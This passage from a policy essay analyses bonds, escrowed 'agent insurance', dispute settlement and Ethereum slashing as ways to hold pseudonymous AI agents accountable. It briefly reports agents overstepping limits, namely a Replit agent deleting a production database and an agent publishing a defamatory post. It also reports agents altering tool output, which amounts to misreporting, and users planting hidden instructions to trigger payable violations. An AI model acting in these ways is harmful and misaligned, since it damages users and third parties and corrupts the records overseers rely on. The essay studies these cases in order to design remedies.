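Bonds can be much larger for risky work. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, calculates a stake of $376,259 for a single high-risk task. With different settings, the stake falls to $324,000 and costs about $89 a day while locked, which implies an interest rate of about 10% a year. The paper concedes that only operators with cheap or idle capital could rationally take on such tasks.

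A bond can also weaken the incentive to stay honest if the capital it ties up is expensive. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal part of the business customers entrust to it and start again under a new identity. In the baseline, honest work earns 6% of the value of that business and cheating captures 70%. At a capital cost of 5% per period, a bond worth half the business would reduce the agent's 6% fee to 3.5%, leaving it less future income to lose by cheating.

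Within the range Gatta and colleagues study, a higher stake never makes an honest agent switch to cheating. But it can reduce the agent's effort, so they recommend the smallest stake that deters misconduct. They also warn that a stake so large that its cost exceeds the fee could defeat its purpose, though they leave that case for later work. These results come from a theoretical model and have not been tested in a real market.

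### Who puts up the money

An operator can deposit the money, have a platform deposit it, or buy a guarantee from a surety, a firm that promises to pay on the operator's behalf and then recovers whatever it pays from the operator. Customers with good credit commonly pay a surety 1% to 3% of the bond's value each year, and others pay more.

| Who posts the $3,334 | Yearly cost to the operator | Who must know the operator's name | Main weakness |
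|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | About $200 to $667 in borrowing costs | Nobody | Shuts out people without savings or credit |
| Platform | Whatever the platform charges | Nobody, unless the platform wants to recover its money | The operator is risking someone else's money |
| Surety | About $33 to $100, or the firm's minimum fee | The surety | The surety may refuse operators who could not repay it |

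Bail works in a similar way. *The Bail System* describes how a US defendant can pledge assets as security for appearing at trial or have a professional bondsman post the bond. The court knows who the defendant is, but an agent registry would only need to know that the surety can pay, not who the operator is.

A surety preserves more of the operator's incentive than a platform that absorbs losses, because the operator still owes the money. The surety also has a reason to examine operators before accepting them. But it cannot recover $3,334 from someone who doesn't have it, so it may ask a poor operator for collateral, which leaves the operator with the original problem of finding the money. Sureties also have little loss history for agents to base their prices on.

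### Licence and customs bonds

Governments have long required bonds from businesses that could leave customers or the state unpaid. California requires a licensed building contractor to have a $25,000 bond, usually from a surety. The amount is the same however many jobs the contractor has, and all claimants share it, so claims against a contractor who abandons several large jobs can easily exhaust it.

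In the US, an importer with a continuous customs bond generally needs cover equal to 10% of the duties, taxes and fees it paid over the previous year, with a minimum of $50,000. When tariffs rose in 2025, many importers had to buy larger bonds.

This formula works less well when the final amount owed is decided late. The United States may set the final anti-dumping duty on a shipment long after the goods have entered the country, and by then the importer may have disappeared. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2016 that about $2.3 billion in anti-dumping and related duties remained uncollected. An agent registry that set bonds from last year's activity would have a similar problem with agents whose activity grows quickly and with harms that take years to discover.

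### Bonded email

The closest precedent for bonding automated activity online is Bonded Sender, which the mail-server maker IronPort developed in 2002. Under the plan described in *Pre-Approval for Mass E-Mailers on Tap* (Chen, 2002), bulk emailers would deposit cash with a neutral party and lose a little of it when recipients complained. In return, more of their messages would get past spam filters. IronPort designed the platform to remove senders' anonymity, according to *NAI Links With IronPort's Bonded Sender Program* (Internet News, 2003).

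The bonds that bulk emailers posted under Ironport's Bonded Sender scheme were small. *How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, 2004) reports that they ranged from $250 for a small nonprofit to $4,000 or more for a company sending unlimited mail. A company sending five million messages a month posted $1,000 and paid $2,750 in fees. About 50 companies had joined, including Amazon. Each chargeable complaint cost the sender $20, which went to an educational charity, so the scheme could deter spam but did not compensate its recipients.

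Senders rarely lost money. According to EarthWeb's *Whitelists Battle for Market Share*, the scheme allowed one free complaint per million messages each month, and its product manager counted only 15 to 20 penalties in the early months of 2004. At $20 each, those penalties total at most $400 across all members. He also said that unfiltered email, including spam, drew only 14 complaints per million messages. At that rate, a company sending five million messages a month would have owed $1,300 a month, more than its whole bond. The small number of penalties therefore suggests that members sent much less unwanted mail than average, though the scheme had also vetted them before they joined.

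Members risked losing better email delivery as well as the deposit. Davis (2005), in *Return Path*, reports company figures for 20 clients whose delivery rates rose by an average of 20%. For a business that depends on email, losing that advantage was probably worse than losing $1,000.

Return Path, an email services company, bought the scheme in 2005 and dropped the bond in April 2006. Its chief executive explained in *A New Season for Bonded Sender* (2006) that purchasing departments did not understand how or why to post a bond. Senders could not tell why they were losing money, and email providers still received too many complaints about members. The company introduced stricter standards and removed many senders, after which Microsoft reported a drop of nearly 90% in complaints. This suggests that excluding senders from the list controlled spam better than the small bonds had. It does not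 show that bonds are useless, because the account comes from the seller and several things changed at once.

The change confused people who relied on the scheme. In Scheidell (2008), *too many FP's for RCVD_IN_BSP_TRUSTED*, a bug report for the spam filter SpamAssassin, one developer defended favouring members on the grounds that they would "lose real money" if they sent spam, although the bond had ended two years earlier. Other developers could not find a way to report a sender, though Return Path later supplied an address. An agent registry should publish whether each bond is still in force and how to claim against it, because q is close to zero if victims cannot find the complaint form.

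### Withdrawals and top-ups

An operator who can withdraw the bond at any time can cheat, take the money out and leave before anyone complains. The registry therefore has to hold the bond for some time after the agent stops work, and longer if a claim is pending. Suppose victims could eventually prove 60% of offences, but a third of those cases come to light only after 30 days. If the registry returns the bond at 30 days, q falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the necessary bond rises from $3,333 to $5,000. Holding the bond for longer allows it to be smaller but ties up the operator's money for more time.

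Payments for individual jobs can work the same way. Carroll's system holds back 10% of the price for a period after the agent finishes. Construction clients do this because defects often appear after the builder has left. The holdback suits small defects better than fraud, because a customer who has lost everything recovers only a tenth of the price.

Each paid claim leaves less money to deter the next offence. If a $1,500 claim reduces the $3,334 bond to $1,834, the operator expects to forfeit only $1,100 for a further $2,000 fraud. The registry should suspend the agent until the operator restores the full amount. US freight brokers, who arrange transport between shippers and hauliers, must similarly maintain $75,000 in security. Under rules that took effect in January 2026, the regulator can suspend a broker that does not promptly make up a shortfall.

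A bond can also become too small as an agent succeeds. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a better reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more to steal. Under some conditions, the gain from stealing grows faster than the value of staying honest. A registry could require the operator to add to the bond whenever the agent's activity passes a threshold, or refuse the agent new work until the operator does.

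### The objection that bonds favour the rich

Many individuals could not afford a $3,334 deposit, though it is trivial for a large company. Shavell makes this objection more precisely with the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude firms that have less than that but are able and willing to pay $100,000 for the risk they create. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) again finds that such requirements can improve incentives but may keep out people with few assets who ought to take part.

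Some evidence suggests that large bonds exclude honest small businesses. When the United States raised the freight brokers' bond from $10,000 to $75,000 in 2013, thousands of brokers lost their authority to operate. It is hard to know how many were honest small businesses, since some had probably stopped trading already.

One reply is that exclusion is sometimes right. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapt Shavell's model to cases where people affect the size of a harm rather than its likelihood. They find that banning people who could not pay can be the best policy. This may apply to an agent that moves large sums of other people's money, but hardly to one that suggests fixes to free software.

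For low-risk agents, it would be better to reduce the bond along with the agent's powers. A hobbyist might post $50 for an agent that can submit 10 code changes a week and cannot publish elsewhere or spend money. A surety would let the hobbyist pay a small yearly fee instead of a deposit. AgentCity suggests that small operators pool their money, but then each member bears only part of the cost of its own misconduct, so the pool must be able to expel members. Charities or platforms could also subsidise bonds, though an operator with none of their own money at stake has less to fear from losing the bond.

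A scheme could let people give their legal name instead of a deposit. This would admit poor operators, but only people who can afford the deposit would keep their privacy. The dissident whose agent translates banned news may have both little money and the strongest reason to stay unnamed. A scheme that offers this choice should include an option in which a third party holds the name and nobody else sees it.

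### Harms no bond can cover

Some harms are too large for an ordinary operator's deposit to cover. An agent that disables a hospital's computers could contribute to deaths, and one that publishes thousands of medical records cannot make them private again. A bond large enough to compensate the victims even in part would exclude almost all operators. For these risks, it makes more sense to restrict what agents can access, or to require insurance that spreads the cost over many operators.

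Bonds also fail against people who do not mind losing the money. Someone who wants to ruin a rival or influence an election may treat $3,334 as the price of doing so. Voluntary schemes also miss the worst offenders, who never join. An analyst quoted by Chen predicted in 2002 that Bonded Sender would control legitimate bulk mail but not the spam that bothered users. Shavell suggests criminal penalties, including prison, for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets. Imposing those penalties would require the operator's name.

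## Proving a claim and paying it from escrow

The evidence for a claim against a bond is usually on the operator's computers. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe how little compensation a customer can count on today. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally cap liability at twelve months of fees. When an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database in 2025, the customer was offered a refund only because the chief executive chose to do so. An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, investigators found that in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had altered their tools' output.

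Two systems published in autumn 2026 handle a claim from harm to payment. Both keep the operator's deposit in a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds and releases money by fixed rules, so they can pay a victim without the operator's legal name. Hua and colleagues' system pays a fixed sum when an agent breaks a stated rule. The other, Recourse, pays for the loss that remains after an attempted repair.

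### A promise with money behind it

In verifiable agent insurance, the operator first registers a promise, which consists of a rule that a program can check, the settings for that rule, a payout for breaking it and a reserve to fund the payouts. For example, the operator of an email assistant might promise that the assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The operator offers 0.1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for each violation and deposits 1 ether, enough for ten payouts. The contract stores the payout and a fingerprint of the rule and its settings, so the operator cannot weaken the promise later without being noticed.

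The prototype supports five kinds of rule, which forbid destructive actions without permission, actions outside a set scope, payments to unapproved merchants or above a cap, messages to unlisted recipients, and more than a set number of actions. A program can check all of these from a log. It could also check a ban on paying a particular account number, but not a ban on paying "people I don't like", because that requires interpretation.

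Despite its name, this is an escrowed guarantee rather than insurance in the ordinary sense. The money comes from the operator's own deposit, and no insurer charges a premium or pools the risks of many operators. It is like a shop's offer of £50 for a late delivery, with the £50 already held by someone else. The payout does not depend on what the victim lost. The operator chooses the size of the reserve, and if it runs out, a valid claim goes unpaid until somebody adds money.

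### A log the operator cannot rewrite

Hua and colleagues' recording software runs inside the agent's harness, the program that passes the model's requests to its tools. The software records each request to a tool, the result, and any permission the user gave. The operator keeps the full log because it may contain private data. After every new record, the software computes a fingerprint of the log so far, signs it and sends it to the user as a "signed checkpoint". If the operator later changes or deletes a record that the checkpoint covers, the log's fingerprint will no longer match the one the user received.

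An operator might also try to run an action without recording it. To prevent this, the software signs a notice before each action and waits for the user's program to store it. The software also posts fingerprints to the blockchain, by default after ten new records or 30 seconds. This gives some protection to users who don't keep their own checkpoints.

Hua and colleagues tested this on Base, a low-cost network built on Ethereum. In one test, an agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the operator deleted the record before any fingerprint of it reached the blockchain. A claim without the signed checkpoint failed because the remaining log showed no violation, but the same claim succeeded when the checkpoint was included.

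These protections depend on the operator installing the software correctly and leaving it unmodified, and Hua and colleagues do not try to defend against operators who tamper with the harness. Trusting the operator may be reasonable for a company whose corporate customers can audit it, but not for an unknown person running OpenClaw at home, who can edit any program on the machine. For such operators, a registry would do better to rely on evidence from the services where the agent acts, such as the signed requests that a code-hosting site has kept.

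### From complaint to payment

A user who notices a violation files a claim naming the session and the promise, and attaches the latest signed checkpoint. The user also posts a bond, which discourages unfounded claims. The contract then sets aside the payout from the reserve.

The operator has three days to send the log and the rule's settings to an independent verifier. The verifier compares them with the stored fingerprints and runs the rule on the log. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it did not, the payout returns to the reserve and the operator receives the user's bond. If the operator sends nothing within three days, or sends a log that does not match the fingerprints, the verifier rules for the user.

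The default ruling is especially valuable against an unidentified operator, because no court could order that operator to hand over documents. Under the default ruling, an operator who stays silent loses. But as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, a payment does not prove that the agent broke its promise, since an honest operator who loses records in a server failure also has to pay. A registry that publishes operators' track records should therefore list defaults separately from proven violations.

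If the verifier hasn't ruled after ten days, the user can withdraw the claim and recover the bond. Users normally have at most 30 days after a session closes to submit a claim. That is enough time to report a deleted file, but perhaps not a leak that the victim discovers a year later.

### How many violations the system caught

Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated tasks. It detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs in which an agent broke a rule, or 63.6%. The rate depended heavily on what the logs contained. It was above 90% in AgentDojo, where attackers plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In τ³-bench, where agents serve airline and shop customers, it was 16% for one model and 19% for the other, mainly because customers gave their consent in ordinary conversation, which a program cannot reliably interpret.

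The researchers then changed the software to record information such as a customer's approval of an action as structured log entries. Detections rose to 566, or 79.8%. The change made no difference in the third set, ClawsBench, where the system caught three of eight violations both times.

False alarms were less common. The system flagged 20 of 298 clean runs (6.7%) with the original logs and 22 (7.4%) with the structured ones. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and supplied her address. The system counted this as a violation because the address was in the request but not on the list of permitted recipients.

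Even a 7% false alarm rate could be expensive for honest operators, because violations are likely to be much rarer in real use than in these tests. Suppose 2% of an agent's sessions contain a violation. In 1,000 sessions, the system would catch about 16 of the 20 violations but also flag about 72 of the 980 clean sessions. Not every user with a wrongly flagged session would file a claim, but those who did would win, because the verifier applies the same mechanical rule.

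The detection rates are uncertain. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models classified runs as breaking a rule or not by majority vote. When two people checked 30 runs from each set, they agreed with the models on 27 τ³-bench runs and 24 ClawsBench runs. They found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, only one of which the models had detected.

Recording a session costs less than one cent in blockchain fees, not counting the fees for registering the promise and opening the session. Filing a claim costs about half a cent, and a verdict costs about a fifth of a cent. With OpenClaw, the signed checkpoints add about 1.3% to the time the agent takes for each action.

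### Paying for the loss that remains

A fixed payout can be far smaller or far larger than a victim's loss. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed Recourse to tie the payment to a measured loss (*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*).

Bindschaedler and colleagues divide an agent's actions into three classes. Reversible actions, such as editing a file whose earlier versions are saved, need no claim because software can undo them. Compensable actions, such as a deletion that a backup mostly repairs, cause damage that the parties can limit and measure. Excluded actions, such as leaking data or sending money that nobody can recall, have no reliable repair and no credible limit on the harm. They want a person to approve excluded actions in advance.

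Before the agent may take a compensable action, the operator registers a contract for it and locks up a bond. The contract states what the agent may do and where, how to repair a mistake, which losses it covers, how to calculate the payout and what evidence counts. If something goes wrong, a routing test decides what happens to the claim:

| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the contract meet the conditions for cover before the agent acted? | The claim is ineligible |
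| Did the agent stay within its scope and cause only covered kinds of loss? | Recourse excludes the claim |
| Is the evidence good enough, is there a valid record of the repair, does the formula give a figure, and is the bond sufficient? | Arbitrators decide, up to the contract's cap |

A claim that passes all three stages takes a quick route, in which the contract pays unless someone objects.

The main example is an over-broad delete in a Postgres database. The contract lets an agent delete rows in one named section of the database and provides for restoring them from a snapshot. The payout depends on the rows lost and the downtime and is capped at $1,000. The operator's bond is $10,000. Suppose the contract pays $1 per lost row and $2 per minute of downtime, and the agent wrongly deletes 5,000 rows. The snapshot restores all but 400 of them in an hour, so the payout is $520, with $400 for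 the rows and $120 for the downtime. If the contract paid before the repair, the claim for the rows alone would be $5,000, five times the cap.

Because of the second question in the routing test, Recourse excludes a claim if the agent deletes rows in a section it had no permission to touch, although this is worse behaviour than deleting too much in a permitted section. Recourse relies on its software to block such actions beforehand, as it did in 19 of 60 trials with database, code and cloud software. Verifiable agent insurance handles this case better because it pays out when an agent acts outside its permitted scope. An operator could use both, with a fixed payout for breaking a limit and a measured one for mistakes within it.

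A claim can take the quick route if the company hosting the database signs the record of the deletion, or if anyone can check the record against public data. If only the operator's software signed the record, the evidence is weaker and the claim goes to arbitration. All the records in those 60 trials were signed only by the operator's software, and Bindschaedler and colleagues have not yet connected Recourse to a commercial host that signs its own records. The quick route is therefore not yet available for real claims about private databases.

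### What the blockchain added

In simulated Postgres failures, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that only checked permissions and repaired what it could. In the runs that Bindschaedler and colleagues report in most detail, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Recourse paid 1,198 units in compensation, which was less than half of the reduction. The other 1,332 units came from blocking some of the agent's actions.

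An ordinary escrow account held by a central company also left 2,470 units uncompensated. The two results had to match because the researchers gave both systems the same payout rule and stream of failures. The simulation therefore supports refusing uncovered actions and setting money aside, but provides no evidence that a blockchain reduces losses.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain helps when the parties do not trust a common escrow holder. Nobody can withhold the deposit or stop an outsider from challenging a claim, and the record of past claims remains available if the operator shuts down. These advantages follow from the design, and the simulation did not measure them. They matter most when an agent works across several companies. A platform that already holds its users' deposits, and would lose business if it cheated them, could run the same scheme with a bank account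 and a database.

At the fee rate Hua and colleagues paid on Base, an uncontested claim would cost a few cents in transaction fees, not counting bonds and arbitrators' fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $278 for such a claim on the same network, or 28% of the $1,000 cap in the database example, because they assumed a fee rate thousands of times higher.

### When someone will challenge a false claim

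The quick route is called "optimistic" settlement because it treats a claim as true unless someone challenges it. The claimant posts a bond and states the loss. Anyone may dispute the claim within a fixed period by posting their own bond, and a judge then decides which side loses its bond. Meanwhile, the agent can keep working as long as the operator's deposit covers both the open claims and the agent's new actions.

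This works only if somebody checks the claims. Let b be the claimant's bond, γ the challenger's bond as a share of b, c the cost of inspecting the claim, and p the chance that a challenge succeeds. A successful challenger wins b, an unsuccessful one loses γb, and both pay c. Challenging is worthwhile on average if

pb − (1 − p)γb − c ≥ 0.

Dividing by b and solving for p gives the lowest chance of success that justifies a challenge:

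p* = (γ + c/b) / (1 + γ).

Suppose the claimant's bond is $500, the challenger must match it, and an inspection costs $25. Then γ is 1, c/b is 0.05 and p* is 1.05 ÷ 2, or 0.525. A watcher (an outsider who checks claims for profit) will challenge if the chance of winning is at least 52.5%. Halving the challenger's bond lowers p* to about 0.37, which brings in more challengers, including more who are wrong. If both bonds are only $50, p* rises to 0.75. Once an inspection costs as much as the claimant's bond, p* reaches 1 and no outsider can profit from a challenge.

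Raising the claimant's bond attracts watchers but may exclude victims. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMA, which Recourse uses for optimistic settlement, typically requires $750 from each side in disputes over prediction markets. Someone who has just lost $520 may not have $750 to deposit.

The formula also understates the difficulty, because watchers must inspect honest claims too. A watcher who pays $25 to inspect each claim and wins $500 for each false one makes money only if more than 5% of claims are false. If fewer are false, watchers lose money and stop checking, and the next false claim is likely to succeed. Recourse does not pay watchers for this work. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulation, losses rose about fivefold when claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged the claims.

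Operators have a stronger incentive than outsiders to challenge a false claim, because the claim takes money from their own deposit. An operator who defeats a false $520 claim keeps the $520 and wins the claimant's $500 bond. With the same inspection cost and a matching bond, a 35% chance of winning is enough to justify a challenge. But operators have the same incentive to challenge a true claim if they hope the judge will make a mistake.

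### Who judges a disputed claim

A scheme can give disputed claims to a trusted verifier, a platform's staff, paid jurors or the holders of a digital token. Hua and colleagues use a verifier. It works well for rules that a program can apply, but it cannot decide whether a repair was adequate. Platform staff can interpret evidence, but they have to spend time on every dispute and may favour the platform's larger customers.

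Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, uses paid jurors. *Accord* (2026), a design for a similar service, describes how Kleros works. Jurors deposit tokens, and the system draws them at random, with better odds for larger deposits. They vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Jurors who sided with the largest group earn fees and take the deposits of those who did not. Each appeal doubles the panel and adds one juror, so a panel of three grows to seven, then 15, then 31, and bribing a majority becomes more expensive each time. One weakness is that jurors earn money for agreeing with one another, even when they are wrong.

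UMA sends disputes to a vote of its token holders, and those with more tokens at stake have more votes. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, uses UMA to decide who has won, so there is a long record of these rulings. Most outcomes never reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. Votes take 48 to 96 hours, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes and found that 54% concluded only that someone had proposed an outcome too early. Token voting therefore seems able to correct routine mistakes.

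UMA has done worse when a few holders had a lot to gain. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Voters accepted "Yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. According to *Accord*, a single actor with about 25% of the votes changed the result. Control of UMA was still concentrated later that year. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and 13 held more than the 65% needed to pass a ruling.

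Liu and colleagues point out that victims of a captured vote have no remedy, because the winning side defines the correct answer, so it cannot be penalised for a wrong one. They estimate that in 24 of about 3,000 disputed markets, someone could have gained more from a false ruling than the stake needed to control the vote. They propose letting anyone post a bond to appeal a ruling to a trusted reviewer, who could seize the stakes of voters who backed a false outcome and use the money to compensate users.

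Other disputes arose from unclear wording. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran depended on whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" end to hostilities that the contract required. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders controlled half the voting power. Another market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June, and that the market resolved to "No". Two traders sued Polymarket in July for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

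Claims against agents would usually be too small to justify buying a quarter of the votes, so the danger of capture is probably lower than Polymarket's record suggests. Polymarket's trouble with wording is more relevant, since "over-broad" and "unauthorised" are at least as debatable as "permanent". Nechepurenko found that Polymarket often clarified a question's rules after it had already registered the question for a ruling. An agent scheme should settle its definitions when the operator registers a promise. Storing a fingerprint of the promise, as Hua and colleagues do, prevents later changes but does not make a vague rule clearer.

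Privacy is another reason to avoid an open vote. An agent's log may contain customers' messages or clues to the operator's identity, and whoever judges a disputed claim has to read it. A single verifier can promise to keep the log confidential, but a token vote may require showing it to anyone who buys a token.

| Judge | Suitable claims | Who sees the log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted verifier | Breaches of rules a program can check | One firm | Users depend on that firm's honesty |
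| Platform staff | Disputes that need interpretation | The platform | May favour the platform or its large customers |
| Paid jurors | Disputes that need interpretation | A panel that grows on appeal | Jurors earn money for agreeing with the majority |
| Token voters | Disputes over public facts | Potentially anyone | A few large holders can decide the result |

To protect the operator's name, it seems better to use a confidential verifier for mechanical rules and a small panel bound to secrecy for everything else. Hua and colleagues also suggest replacing the verifier with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let the operator prove the result of the check without showing anyone the log. This would work only for rules that a program can apply.

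### Violations staged for money

A fixed payout gives users a reason to make an agent misbehave. A user could hide instructions in a document and claim the money once the agent follows them. Hua and colleagues deliberately allow such claims, because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever a user tells it. The payout works like a reward for finding a security flaw. Each session allows only one payout per promise, but someone with a reliable trick could repeat it in new sessions, and ten sessions would empty the email assistant's 1-ether reserve. The operator can withdraw the promise for new sessions after the first successful claim, but has to notice the problem in time.

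Recourse is less exposed to this, because a customer who gets their own data deleted on purpose receives only the calculated value of the data that the repair did not recover, and so profits only if the formula overvalues that data.

An operator can also stage violations to get its own deposit back. It opens sessions posing as a customer, triggers the violation and claims the reserve before the real victims do. Users can check the size of the reserve before they start a session, but the operator may empty it before they file. Claims already in the queue are safe, since the contract pays them in the order they arrived. Hua and colleagues note that an operator can do this only once, because everyone can see the empty reserve and the operator's reputation suffers. This limit offers little protection if the operator can easily start again under a new pseudonym.

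This attack undermines both the bond's deterrent effect and victims' compensation, because an operator who forfeits $10,000 to itself loses nothing. One remedy is to send part of every forfeited sum to a separate fund for victims. If half went to the fund, the operator would recover only $5,000 of a $10,000 reserve, but the reserve would have to be twice as large to pay each direct claimant the same amount. Another is to hold all payouts until the deadline for claims, then divide the reserve among the valid claims. Real victims would get something, but the operator could increase its share by filing many claims of its own.

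Optimistic settlement does not reliably catch this kind of fraud. The operator normally has the strongest incentive to challenge a false claim, but it will not challenge one it filed itself, so the reserve depends on outside watchers to do so.

### Leaks and damaged reputations

Recourse does not cover data leaks, irreversible transfers or damage to someone's reputation. Verifiable agent insurance can cover some leaks, because the victim only has to prove that the agent broke a rule, for example by sending a file to an unlisted recipient. But the payout does not depend on how many people the file reaches, so it works better as a penalty than as compensation.

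Hua and colleagues reviewed nine real incidents and found that their system might have applied to eight, provided that the agents' software had recorded the right details. That condition is hard to meet. For example, if an agent deletes files through a general-purpose command line, the log shows the command but not necessarily which files it deleted. The ninth incident, the MJ Rathbun agent's attack on Shambaugh, did not fit at all because a program cannot decide whether a post is defamatory.

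A narrower promise might have covered the post. The operator could have promised that the agent would publish nothing without a person's recorded approval, which a program can check. The operator said that they had not read the post before it appeared. If that is true, the agent would have broken the promise. Shambaugh still could not have filed a claim, because only a session's registered user may do so and he was not a user of the agent. A registry could solve this by letting anyone named in a post file a claim. But an operator who had read and approved the post would have kept the promise, and Shambaugh would have needed a human judge to decide whether the post was defamatory and how much it had harmed him.

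## What pseudonymous finance shows about deposits without names

Nobody has yet run a large bond scheme for AI agents. The closest evidence comes from blockchain finance, where people hold money under cryptographic keys and often never learn who they are dealing with. Some of its deposit schemes have worked very well, but in others the people holding the money stole it.

### Validator deposits on Ethereum

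The Ethereum blockchain relies on validators, programs that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them. Anyone can run a validator by depositing at least 32 ether, without giving a name. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) reports that about 881,000 validators held 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026, or 35.9% of the total supply. Many of these validators belong to well-known companies, such as the exchange Kraken, so only some of the deposits come from unnamed people.

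Slashing is the automatic taking of part or all of a deposit after a proven violation. eth2book's *Part 2*, a chapter of a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that validators are slashed for contradicting themselves, either by proposing two different blocks for the same 12-second slot or by casting conflicting votes. Validators sign everything they send, so two contradictory messages from one key are enough to prove the violation. Any validator whose turn it is to propose a block can include the two messages in it. The other computers on the network then check the signatures, and the software deducts the penalty from the deposit.

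Computer scientists call the resulting guarantee "accountable safety". *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines it as the ability, if the network's safety fails, to identify at least a set number of violators with cryptographic proof, with a negligible chance of wrongly identifying an honest validator as one. An operator who breaks a rule by accident still counts as a violator.

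Ethereum detects violations quickly and seems to catch nearly all of them. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023 and found that the network had identified 81% of the violations within ten slots, or two minutes. *Don't Trust, Verify* found that Beaconcha.in, a popular website for looking up Ethereum's records, was wrong in every case where it listed a slashable act as unpunished. Those cases made up more than 75% of the slashable acts on the website.

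### How much a validator loses

A slashed validator first loses 1/4,096 of its balance under the current rules in Ethereum's *Electra* specification, or about 0.008 ether on a deposit of 32. The rate used to be 1/32, or 1 ether on the same deposit. Ethereum reduced it when it raised the maximum balance per validator to 2,048 ether, because a validator of that size would have lost 64 ether for one mistake. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* calculates that such a validator now loses 0.5 ether. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* argues for penalties that are high for critical attacks but do not deter operators from useful changes, such as merging their validators.

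The validator must then leave, but its deposit stays locked for about 36 days, during which it pays the usual penalties for missing votes. At the current level of staking, these penalties total about 0.05 ether.

Halfway through that period, Ethereum imposes a correlation penalty based on how much other stake it slashed, as a share of all stake, in the 18 days before and after the offence. The validator loses three times that share of its own balance, up to the whole balance.

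| Share of all stake slashed within the 36 days | Correlation penalty on 32 ether |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 0.01 ether |
| 1% | 0.96 ether |
| 10% | 9.6 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether |

A single validator that sends contradictory messages is probably misconfigured and can do little damage. If a third of validators do so at once, they may be trying to rewrite the record of transactions. A mistake and an attack can produce the same pair of messages, so the network uses the share of validators that fail together as a proxy for intent.

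Ethereum destroys the ether it takes and compensates nobody, so operators cannot recover their own deposits by staging violations. The validator that reports an offence does earn a reward, but only 1/4,096 of the offender's balance. An offender that managed to report itself would recover the initial penalty but still lose the rest.

### How many validators Ethereum has slashed

In the more than five years to June 2026, Ethereum slashed 573 validators in 151 incidents, according to Rated Network's *Slashings*. That is about one for every 1,650 validators active in May 2026, when the same firm's *Network Views* showed 947,144. The share of all validators that ever ran is smaller, because many have left. In February 2024, Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* put the total at 414 out of about 1,174,000 that had ever made a deposit, or 0.035%. Figment (2026), a company that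 runs validators, reports no slashing anywhere on the network from April to June 2026.

Almost all of these cases seem to have been accidents. Apart from one attack on trading infrastructure, eth2book attributes every slashing it explains to an operator who ran the same key on two machines, perhaps to keep a validator online if one machine failed. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes two incidents about 90 minutes apart on 10 September 2025, in which 40 validators lost part of their deposits because of key-handling errors. Large companies make these mistakes too. Rated Network attributes 108 of the slashings to Kraken and 99 to the Swiss firm Bitcoin Suisse.

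There have been almost no deliberate violations, as one would expect if the deposits deter attacks. But nobody knows how many people would have attacked without them, and someone who owns enough ether to attack the network would also lose money if ether's price fell.

Slashing also has drawbacks for honest operators. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) points out that stricter rules make existing validators behave better but discourage new ones from joining, which weakens the network. Deposits can also be used to extort their owners. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) examines an attacker who controls a victim's validators and threatens to get them slashed unless the victim pays. Someone who stole a bonded agent's key could make the same threat.

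### Which agent harms a program could prove

Slashing works without names because the violation consists entirely of signed messages. The same is true of a few kinds of misconduct by agents. An agent that sells the same concert ticket to two buyers signs two promises that cannot both be kept. An operator might also give a customer and a verifier conflicting signed versions of the same log. A bond contract could punish either case automatically, with no judge and almost no risk of penalising an innocent operator.

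But most harms depend on facts outside the agent's messages. A signature doesn't show whether the accusations against Shambaugh were false or whether a customer had agreed to a deletion.

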